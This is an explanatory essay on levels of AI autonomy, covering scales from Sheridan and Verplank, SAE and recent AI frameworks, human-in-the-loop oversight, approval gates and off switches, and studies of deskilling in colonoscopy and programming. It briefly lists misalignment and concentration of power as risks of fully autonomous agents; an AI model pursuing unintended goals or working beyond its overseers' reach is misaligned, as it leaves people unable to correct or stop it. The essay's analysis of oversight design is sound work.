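# Levels of AI autonomy: how they are defined, how people work with AI at each level, and what risks each level brings

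## What does it mean to call an AI system autonomous?

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it works without a person's involvement. A spelling checker that underlines a word and waits has hardly any autonomy, while a program that answers customers' requests overnight with nobody watching has a great deal. Engineers have divided autonomy into numbered levels since the 1970s, first for underwater vehicles, later for aviation and cars, and in the last few years for AI. A system's level describes who checks its work and who can still stop it, not how good it is at the work, although people often confuse the two when they talk about "autonomous AI".

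### Models, agents and what they can do

A *model* is the trained program at the core of a modern AI system. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so developers make it act by putting other software around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traces an agent's behaviour to four layers: the model, the harness (the program that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its requests), the tools, and the environment in which those tools operate. Anthropic is concerned there with security, since a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefits of good training. But developers can also use the outer layers to change how much a system does alone, without retraining the model.

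Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an *AI agent*. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's covers systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's definition includes independence, so a system that must ask permission before every step would barely qualify. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more plainly as software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button. This definition doesn't specify how closely anyone supervises the agent, which makes it useful for studying supervision.

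*Capability* is how well a system can perform tasks, regardless of what its owners allow it to do. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can perform at a given standard. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is highly capable at one task and has almost no generality.

*Autonomy* has two meanings. Roboticists usually mean the ability to operate without a human operator for a long time, and Lassiter and Bent also treat autonomy as a capacity. In this sense, autonomy is one more capability, and a better system has more of it by definition. Feng and colleagues start from the roboticists' wording but define autonomy as how far an agent's developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. Their definition suits questions about risk better, because an ability that nobody switches on doesn't reduce human involvement.

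The "user" in Feng and colleagues' definition need not be human, which matters when agents call on other agents. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user. If the chatbot directs every step, the medical agent has little autonomy by this definition, even though no person has seen the exchange between them. Its autonomy is high when measured by a *person's* involvement, which is the sense that matters for human oversight.

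*Agency*, finally, is the range of actions open to a system through its tools and permissions. Philosophers tend to tie the word to intention, and Feng and colleagues keep intention in their definition, but they use an example about tools to separate agency from autonomy. A service that can only call a calculator might run all day in the background of an accounting program, doing thousands of sums that nobody looks at. It has high autonomy but very low agency, because it has no access to the web, email or anyone's files. An assistant that can browse, send messages and edit documents, but stops for its user's feedback before going further, has far more agency and less autonomy. A developer can change one without changing the other, for example by removing the assistant's email account to reduce its agency, or by letting it send messages without asking to increase its autonomy.

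### One model at several levels

Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment, meaning a particular system in a particular use, and not of a model. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent asked to research generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, tools, environment and request the same, so the model is equally capable in each case, and vary only the user's part. At a low level of autonomy, the user plans the work and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search queries and, when asked, summarises reports. At a higher level, the agent writes the plan and does the reading, then asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over the controls.

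Feng and colleagues describe the level of autonomy as a decision for developers. In practice, developers share that decision with users, and the model's own behaviour also has some effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) documents all three influences in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The default settings require users to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The model itself stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

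These numbers come from one company's product, which programmers use far more than anyone else, and people who stick with a tool for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. These limitations hardly affect the narrower point that we can't say how autonomous a model is without specifying the deployment. The same model in the same product can need one user's approval at every step and work almost unattended for another.

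### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify AI deployments by a person's role in the "loop" of deciding and acting. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. A person *on the loop* watches and can step in, while a person *out of the loop* neither approves actions nor oversees them.

A Claude Code user who keeps the default settings is in the loop. One who turns on automatic approval and watches the screen is on the loop, and one who turns it on and walks away is out of the loop. The last two users have identical settings, so the settings alone don't show which position a person is in. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The company interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring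 them, which seems fair. But an interruption shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment, so it's unclear whether experienced users were watching during the other nine-tenths of turns.

Older writing on automation uses "in the loop" differently, which can confuse people who read both literatures. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class people who monitor an automated system, and people who accept or reject a computer's actions, as out of the loop. Newer writing counts the second group as in the loop. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human-factors standard, follows the older usage. It describes users as out of the loop when adjusting or monitoring the automation takes so much attention that they lose touch with minute-to-minute operations.

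Being "in the loop" in the newer sense means having a role in a procedure, whereas the older sense refers to how closely a person is engaged with the work itself. Someone can therefore approve every action and still be out of the loop in the older sense. Most writing about AI oversight uses the newer sense, and readers can easily forget that it implies little about how much attention the person is paying.

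### Where levels came from

Before anyone wrote a scale of levels, engineers asked which jobs to give to machines. In 1951 Fitts published a list of what "men are better at", including judgment and improvisation, and what "machines are better at", including speed and smooth, precise force. A designer using such a list would assign each function to either a person or a machine. According to Sheridan's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017), popular opinion in the 1970s still held that a system was either automated or not.

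*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) gave the best-known answer to that view. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle with sensors and, usually, mechanical arms. Theirs were for searching underwater and for recovering and handling objects. A computer could do parts of this work while a person did the rest, and Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of work on a ten-level scale.

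The Federal Aviation Administration's standard gives a plain-language version of the ten steps, drawn from later restatements by Sheridan and by the US National Research Council. At step 1 the system offers no assistance. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, which the person can ignore. At step 5 it carries out an action if the person approves. At step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto an action and proceeds if they don't. At step 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at step 10 it acts without human intervention.

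Moving from step 5 to step 6 makes a large difference because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. At step 5, the person is "in the loop": the system waits for approval, so nothing happens if the person is busy, asleep or confused. At step 6, the person is "on the loop", and the system acts unless they stop it within a time limit. From step 7 upwards, the person can at best undo what the system has already done.

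All ten steps of the scale describe how much of a single decision remains with a person, but they measure it in different ways. Steps 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer leaves to the person: a complete set, then a few, then one. Steps 5 and 6 concern whose consent the action needs. Steps 7 to 9 concern how much the computer tells the person afterwards, and on whose initiative.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on its use, and Sheridan replied that the original paper never intended to give any. Designers found guidance in it anyway. The aviation standard that reprints the ten steps also has a rule that automation should go no further than step 4, suggesting a preferred action, in tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman (2020) quotes this remark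 with some sympathy in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, because he objects that placing the levels on a single line makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control.

Most jobs involve more than making a decision, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels instead of the single one Sheridan and Verplank gave it.

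In a hospital ward, a monitor might record patients' vital signs continuously while software turns them into a risk score. The software then suggests a treatment, a doctor decides, and a nurse gives the drug. The first two stages are almost wholly automatic, the third is partly automatic, and the fourth is manual. On the ten-step scale this system sits at step 4 because it only suggests a treatment, so the doctor appears to be fully in charge. But the stage-by-stage profile shows a dependence that the single number doesn't: the doctor may know nothing about the patient's last six hours except what the automated stages have passed on. A coding agent that reads the files, diagnoses the bug, writes a fix and then waits for approval has a similar profile. Parasuraman and colleagues gave a related reason for choosing levels carefully, which is that automation changes what people do as well as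 replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work.

The most familiar levels today are those for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued them in 2014, and the current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The association also publishes a one-page chart that describes each level by what the person in the driver's seat must do (SAE International, 2021).

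| SAE level | What the feature does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Gives warnings and momentary assistance | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | Drive when the feature requests it |
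| 4, High Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while the feature is driving |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Drives under all conditions | Nothing while the feature is driving |

The six levels contain only three different duties. Between SAE Levels 0 and 2 the car does more and more of the physical work, yet the person's obligation stays the same. In the plain wording of Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The big changes for the person come at SAE Level 3, where constant supervision gives way to being ready for a request, and at SAE Level 4, where the requests stop. The step from 4 to 5 takes away the limits on where and when the feature works, which makes it closer to a gain in generality than in autonomy. (Some scales for AI also run from 0 to 5. Their numbers do not correspond to SAE's.)

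An SAE level applies to whichever driving feature is switched on at the time, not to the car as a whole. One car can have features at several levels, so a driver may use two or three levels on a single trip. Levels of autonomy in AI deployments likewise don't describe the whole system. SAE International also deprecates the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving" and prefers "driving automation".

The standard also defines each role by what the system is designed for the person to do, regardless of what the person actually does. In SAE International's example, a driver who has adaptive cruise control on and has stopped watching the road "still has the role of driver", and the feature is still at SAE Level 1.

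## How can autonomy be defined separately from capability?

One way to keep capability and autonomy apart is to give each its own scale. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They wanted to describe progress towards AGI without treating it as a single endpoint.

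They rate capability by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is either "narrow" (a clearly scoped task) or "general" (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

| Performance | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
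| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

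From Competent upwards, the levels compare a system with adults who already have the skill. A system rated Competent at writing English matches the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, a higher standard than the median of all adults. A general system's overall rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. These ratings are now out of date, especially the one for mathematics.

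The general ratings are also less precise than the percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues leave it to a future benchmark to specify which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass.

"Levels of AGI" rates systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. It gives DALL-E 2 an Expert rating because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but adds that the system might be only Competent in practice, since most users didn't know how to write good prompts. The paper uses a second scale to describe how people actually use a system.

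### Six levels of autonomy

That second scale has six levels. For each one, Morris and colleagues give examples, the capability that "unlocks" it and some of the risks it introduces.

| Level | Who does what | Examples | Capability that unlocks it | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper, typing in a text editor | None | Existing risks only |
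| 1, Tool | The person fully controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Search engine, grammar checker | Possible: Emerging narrow AI. Likely: Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill, disruption of established industries |
| 2, Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents, generating code | Possible: Competent narrow AI. Likely: Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
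| 3, Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with a chess program | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as human, rapid societal change |
| 4, Expert | The AI drives the work, and the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: Exceptional narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui, mass job displacement, decline of human exceptionalism |
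| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet unlocked in 2023) | Likely: Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Superintelligence here means a general system with Superhuman performance, and misalignment means that a system pursues goals people did not intend. The risks are examples, and Morris and colleagues give no measurements showing that each one first appears at the level they assign it.

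In this scheme, "expert" is both a standard of performance and the name of Level 4, and a system can meet the standard without operating at that level. Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, has an Expert rating for performance. But checking grammar is one of the examples of Level 1, because the writer stays in full control and accepts or ignores each correction.

The grammar checker illustrates the rule that connects the two scales: "Increasing capabilities unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them." Better performance makes more levels of autonomy available, but designers and users choose among them and may prefer a low one. Morris and colleagues point out that once cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will still have reasons to use one that can't, such as teaching a learner, holding a driving test or enjoying the drive.

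Weak systems can operate at the higher levels, although "unlocking" may suggest a barrier that keeps them out. Anyone can connect a poor model to a company's email and leave it running, and it will then work at Level 5, though it will probably perform badly. "Possible" and "likely" are predictions about when people could successfully deploy and adopt a system at a given level.

In the table, a narrow system needs Expert performance to be a likely consultant, while a general one needs only Emerging performance. The requirement is lower for general systems because their performance varies across tasks. An Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at some tasks, and people can consult it about those.

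### Five roles for the user

Morris and colleagues start with capability and ask which levels of autonomy it makes possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, instead defines each level by the user's role and lists the controls the user must have.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | Controls the user must have | Systems placed there in June 2025 | Nearest level in Morris's scheme |
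|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on demand | Planning, and starting or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Taking over the agent's work, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator | Level 3 |
| Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research | Level 4 |
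| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it can't proceed or needs permission | Approving consequential actions, and choosing which actions need approval | Devin, a coding agent | Level 4 |
| Observer | The agent plans and does everything | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent | Level 5 |

The last column is only an approximate match. The two schemes also use the word "consultant" differently. At Morris's Level 2 the *AI* is the consultant and a person asks it for help, whereas in Feng's scheme the *user* is the consultant and the agent asks the person for help. Morris's consultant level therefore involves less AI autonomy than collaboration, while Feng's involves more. Product names can also be confusing, since the user of OpenAI's Operator is a collaborator in Feng's scheme, not an operator.

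The schemes also differ at their highest level. Feng's observer can only read the agent's logs and switch it off. Morris and colleagues expect a Level 5 system to consult people when it should. An agent that works alone for a week and then asks its owner a question could fit their Level 5, but in Feng's scheme its owner would be closer to an approver than an observer.

### One payment fault at every level

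Suppose a shop's online checkout sometimes charges customers twice. When the payment company is slow to reply, the checkout software treats the payment as failed and sends it again. The shop's developer has an AI agent that can read the logs, edit the code, run tests, release a new version and send refunds. The model and tools stay the same at every level of autonomy, and only the developer's role changes.

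At Level 0 she leaves the agent off and repairs the fault herself. At Level 1 she still works out what is wrong, but uses the agent for tedious jobs, such as searching a month of logs for pairs of identical charges. At Level 2 she asks the agent why customers are paying twice. It reads the code, finds the repeated request and suggests giving each payment a reference number, so that the payment company can ignore duplicates. She decides whether to use the suggestion, then tests and releases the repair. In Feng's terms, she is the operator at Levels 1 and 2.

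At Level 3, the developer and the agent share the job. The agent writes the fix while she writes tests and works out which customers the shop owes money. Each can see and change the other's work. The developer is a collaborator in both schemes.

At Level 4 the agent runs the job, and she acts as either a consultant or an approver. As a consultant, she answers its questions along the way, such as whether the shop would rather refund customers immediately or write to them first. If she is an approver, the agent makes those choices itself and asks for her approval only before it releases the repair or sends money.

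At Level 5, the agent notices the double charges overnight, changes the code, releases it and refunds the customers. The developer is an observer who can read the log in the morning, after the refunds have been paid.

Suppose the agent's repair builds the reference number from the customer's name, the amount and the date, so someone who buys the same gift twice in one day pays for only one. The model is no more likely to make this mistake at Level 5 than at Level 2. But at Level 2 the developer works with the code before any customer uses it, and at Level 3 her own tests might include a repeat purchase. As an approver at Level 4, she sees a finished repair that passes the agent's tests, and nothing prompts her to think about repeat purchases. At Level 5 the shop may discover the flaw only when its accounts don't balance.

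The shop could also limit the damage without changing the agent's level of autonomy by reducing its agency, for instance by taking away its ability to send refunds.

### Capable systems on a short lead, and simple ones left alone

If capability and autonomy are separate, some systems should be high on one and low on the other. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues describe both kinds of system in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They use a very similar distinction, from 2013, between *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control.

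NASA's early Mars rovers had high capability and low autonomy. They could do more for themselves than NASA allowed, but a large team of engineers managed them in detail because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, which implies that NASA was too cautious. That may be unfair, since an agency with one rover on a planet has good reason to restrict it even if it would probably cope.

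A thermostat, by contrast, can do very little, but it runs a house's heating for months without anyone's help. Shneiderman gives higher-stakes examples, including airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which have to act before a person could decide anything. Their designers make up for the missing human control by testing them extensively and monitoring them after release.

These simple devices succeed because their tasks are limited. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a home thermostat wouldn't work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Autonomy and capability are therefore separate settings, but some combinations are unwise. Each task requires a minimum level of capability, and a system below that level will fail when left alone. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term "over-trust" for the error of giving a machine more freedom than it can handle.

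### Objections to separating them

Morris and colleagues' definition of Level 5 seems to mix autonomy with capability. They acknowledge that it implicitly assumes a fully autonomous AI can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Knowing when to ask for help is a capability, and they list it as one elsewhere. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with their table, which lists misalignment as a risk of Level 5. If every Level 5 system were aligned by definition, that risk could not arise.

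A simple fix is to move the assumption of alignment from the definition of Level 5 to the unlocking column. Level 5 would then cover any deployment that runs without a person's involvement, and alignment would be one of the things a system needs to work well there. This would keep badly behaved systems on the scale, which matters for studying risk.

OpenAI's charter combines autonomy and capability by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under a literal reading, a system that outperformed people at nearly every job but had to wait for approval would not be AGI. Morris and colleagues conclude that AGI and autonomy are not necessarily the same thing, but they criticize this definition for other reasons, such as its focus on economic value.

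OpenAI may have had a good reason to include "autonomous" in its charter's definition. If a system needs a person's help at every step, its results show what the two can do together, so we can't say that the system has outperformed anyone. The *ability* to work alone is part of capability, and Lassiter and Bent use "autonomy" in this sense. Feng and colleagues' proposed test of an agent's autonomy is close to this sense, since it measures the least help with which the agent succeeds. But a particular shop may not let a system work alone even if it can. The charter's definition is compatible with separating autonomy from capability if "autonomous" refers to the ability to work alone.

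*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale that measures how much control over how a program runs passes to the model, both from people and from code that developers wrote in advance.

| Kind of system | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
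| Router | Which of the written paths to follow | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Nothing |

This ranking can disagree sharply with one based on a person's involvement. A multi-step agent comes fourth out of five even if its user approves every step. A router that sorts refund requests all night comes second, although nobody is watching it. The difference arises because Mitchell and colleagues count written code as a form of human control, and they have a point. The night-time router can only follow paths that a developer has already laid down, so its worst mistakes are easier to foresee. Their scale therefore measures something useful, but it's closer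 to agency than to autonomy. (They also argue that developers shouldn't build the last kind at all, which depends on a separate claim about risk.)

Shneiderman puts human control and automation on separate axes rather than using a single scale of levels, so a design can score highly on both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaky hands, while its user frames the picture, decides when to take it and can tap the screen to change the focus.

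Shneiderman's best example is the pump that gives pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control for the patient. A more automated pump could choose doses from sensor readings, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets patients press a trigger for more pain relief, then locks the trigger for six to ten minutes to prevent overdoses. He prefers a fourth, in which the patient still has the trigger but software chooses a suitable dose, and staff at a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

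These examples show that a machine can do more of the work without taking decisions away from people, but not that a person can stay in control without being involved. The photographer and the patient both act each time the device is used, so by the definition used for AI agents these devices have low autonomy, however much they automate. The difference is clearer with a land mine, which Shneiderman puts among devices with low automation, presumably because it is so simple, but which kills without anyone's involvement. Morris and colleagues consider his view compatible with theirs, and I agree, provided that "automation" and "autonomy" are not treated as synonyms.

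The most thorough criticism of levels is that they leave out how people and machines depend on each other. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observe that many approaches to human–machine cooperation, from supervisory control to adjustable autonomy, use levels of autonomy to decide who should do which task. They want designers to start with interdependence instead. In the payment example, the developer can't write good tests at Level 3 unless the agent tells her what it has changed. An agent that rewrites half the checkout software without telling her is hard to work with, but its level doesn't show this.

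Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels don't always have a clear order. At Level 3, the payment agent might finish and release its share of the work without any review, while at Level 4 it has to wait for approval before releasing anything. The Level 4 agent leads the whole job, but the Level 3 agent has more freedom in its own part, so it isn't obvious which has more autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense. In 2012 the board recommended that the department abandon its debate over definitions of levels, partly because a mission consists of many changing functions, and people and computers can divide each one differently.

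This argument is strong against using a single number as a plan for developing better machines, which was the Board's main complaint. It's weaker against using levels to describe who can stop a system and when. Such a description can be useful even if it's incomplete, but it works better for a single action than for a whole system.

### Rating capability and permission separately

Frameworks published in 2026 respond to these criticisms in different ways. The most direct response is *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), engineers at ExxonMobil. It rates each system separately for capability, from C1 to C5, and for the autonomy it is allowed, from A1 to A5. The paper compares AI agents to employees, who may be fully able to do something and still need a manager's approval.

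The capability rating is assigned first and determines the highest autonomy level a system may have. A C4 system, which can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, may have at most A4, where people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they lower the permitted level until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

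ExxonMobil has deployed two systems with less autonomy than their capability would allow. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents rates C3, but together they can trace a gap to its cause and start a repair, so the whole system rates C4. It runs at A3, under supervision, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, where it may only give advice, because a mistake is hard to undo once the wrong equipment is down a well.

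Zheng and colleagues see these deployments as evidence that their framework manages risk effectively. The deployments show that a large company can rate autonomy and capability separately. But the engineers rated their own company's systems and don't compare outcomes at different settings, so we can't tell how much harm the lower levels prevented. The ceiling also suits complex systems better than simple ones. A thermostat would rate C1 at most, which limits it to A1, where a system does nothing until a person calls on it, even though thermostats switch the heating on and off by themselves.

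*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines Feng's five roles with five levels of agency. An agent at the lowest level can only work with text that someone gives it. The next levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, and finally changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Two of the paper's examples show that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. A "supertool" can update official records, but only when its user orders each step. An "autonomous monitor" reads new legislation all day and writes briefings without supervision, but it can't change any official record.

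They argue that the two settings are linked in practice, because people have fewer chances to correct an agent that works with less supervision, so it needs tighter limits on what it can do. This is advice about which combinations to choose, and the settings can still be defined separately. Their diagram of the trade-off is a sketch and isn't based on a formal relationship.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, goes further and sets a maximum level for each action. The framework is for software security, and it has five criteria:

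- how much harm a wrong action would do
- whether someone can undo it quickly
- whether there is time for a person to review it
- whether an independent check exists, such as a test that doesn't rely on the same model
- whether an attacker could influence the information the system acts on

Under these rules, a system may test software in isolation with full autonomy. It may release a repair on its own if the repair has passed reliable tests and the software can automatically return to the previous version. A person must approve every change to the code that controls who can log in, and only people may change the specification of what the software should do.

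These criteria would split the work on the payment fault into several levels. The agent could search the logs and run tests alone. It could release the repair to a few customers, with an automatic return to the old version if anything went wrong. Refunds would probably need approval, because the shop can't easily get the money back. The shop would also decide whether two identical purchases in a day count as a mistake, which it wasn't asked before the flawed repair was made. Splitting the work this way answers the Defense Science Board's complaint about single levels for whole missions, although someone still has to decide how much harm counts as "high". Ghanem leaves those thresholds to a named person who answers for the results.

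An agent's level can also change as it gains experience. In Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, each skill moves separately from observing, to writing drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, to producing work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally to acting alone under monitoring. Promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct:

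correction rate = corrected outputs ÷ all outputs in the batch

After the observation stage, a skill can move up only if its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier and below a fixed limit. If the developers have a reliable automatic score for quality, enough of the outputs must also pass that. A person must then authorise the promotion. Suppose the limit is 5% and each batch contains 50 outputs. A skill that needed ten corrections three batches ago and needs two now has gone from 20% to 4%, so it meets both conditions on the rate. Demotion happens automatically if the rate climbs too high.

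Capability is therefore necessary for more autonomy in this system but never sufficient. This is Morris's unlocking rule in a form a computer can enforce. Taken literally, the first condition blocks a skill that has never needed a correction, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. In a pilot, Weber and Taneja tested their method of scoring outputs on small sets of 40 to 60 prompts, but not the promotion rule. They also recognise the harder problem that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent has become good at the job or that its reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend planting deliberate errors from time to time to find out which.

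## What are the risks when AI is a tool or a consultant?

At Levels 1 and 2, the AI's output has no effect until a person acts on it. The person decides what needs doing, uses the AI for part of it, judges the answer and acts. A writer with a grammar checker may do this dozens of times on a page. The checker underlines "their", and the writer sees that it should be "there" and changes it.

The main safeguard at both levels is the user's judgment of the answer, which can be much harder at Level 2. At Level 1, the writer already knows the difference between the two words, so judging the suggestion takes a second. Someone who asks a language model to summarise forty documents can't fully judge the summary without reading the documents, which is the job they wanted to avoid. Similarly, when the developer with the faulty checkout asks the agent why customers are paying twice, she needs to know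 how the payment company handles repeated requests to tell whether the explanation is right or only sounds plausible.

Morris and colleagues list loss of skill as a risk of Level 1 and over-trust as a risk of Level 2. The two risks are connected, because people need skill to recognise bad advice. Loss of skill is also a risk at Level 2. Most of the experiments on it used chatbots that could produce complete answers, and such chatbots are consultants.

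### Losing a skill

People keep a skill through practice and feedback on their mistakes, and AI can reduce both. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked software developers to compare programming with and without AI. With AI, they reported reading less documentation, talking through fewer problems with colleagues, getting somewhat less feedback on their code, and spending less time stepping through code line by line to see what it does. They reported little or no change in writing original code or fixing bugs. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that developers lose practice at understanding code more than at producing it.

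The best-known evidence of professionals losing a skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software draws a box around anything on the screen that might be an adenoma. The doctor does everything else, so the software is roughly a Level 1 tool.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before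 and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The number of advanced adenomas they found per procedure hardly changed.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the fall. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors' heavier workload may explain the fall.

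A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

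| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last stages. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. When the Polish doctors' unassisted work got worse, they were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. A temporary loss would fit an explanation based on attention, since an earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

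The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill, though, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

### Never gaining the skill

Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used a particular library (a collection of ready-made code). The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI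 group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing their errors themselves. This matters for oversight because developers have to find the errors in code that an AI writes.

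Within the AI group, scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more whatever they did. Everyone took the quiz within about an hour of the tasks, which is too soon to show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library at work.

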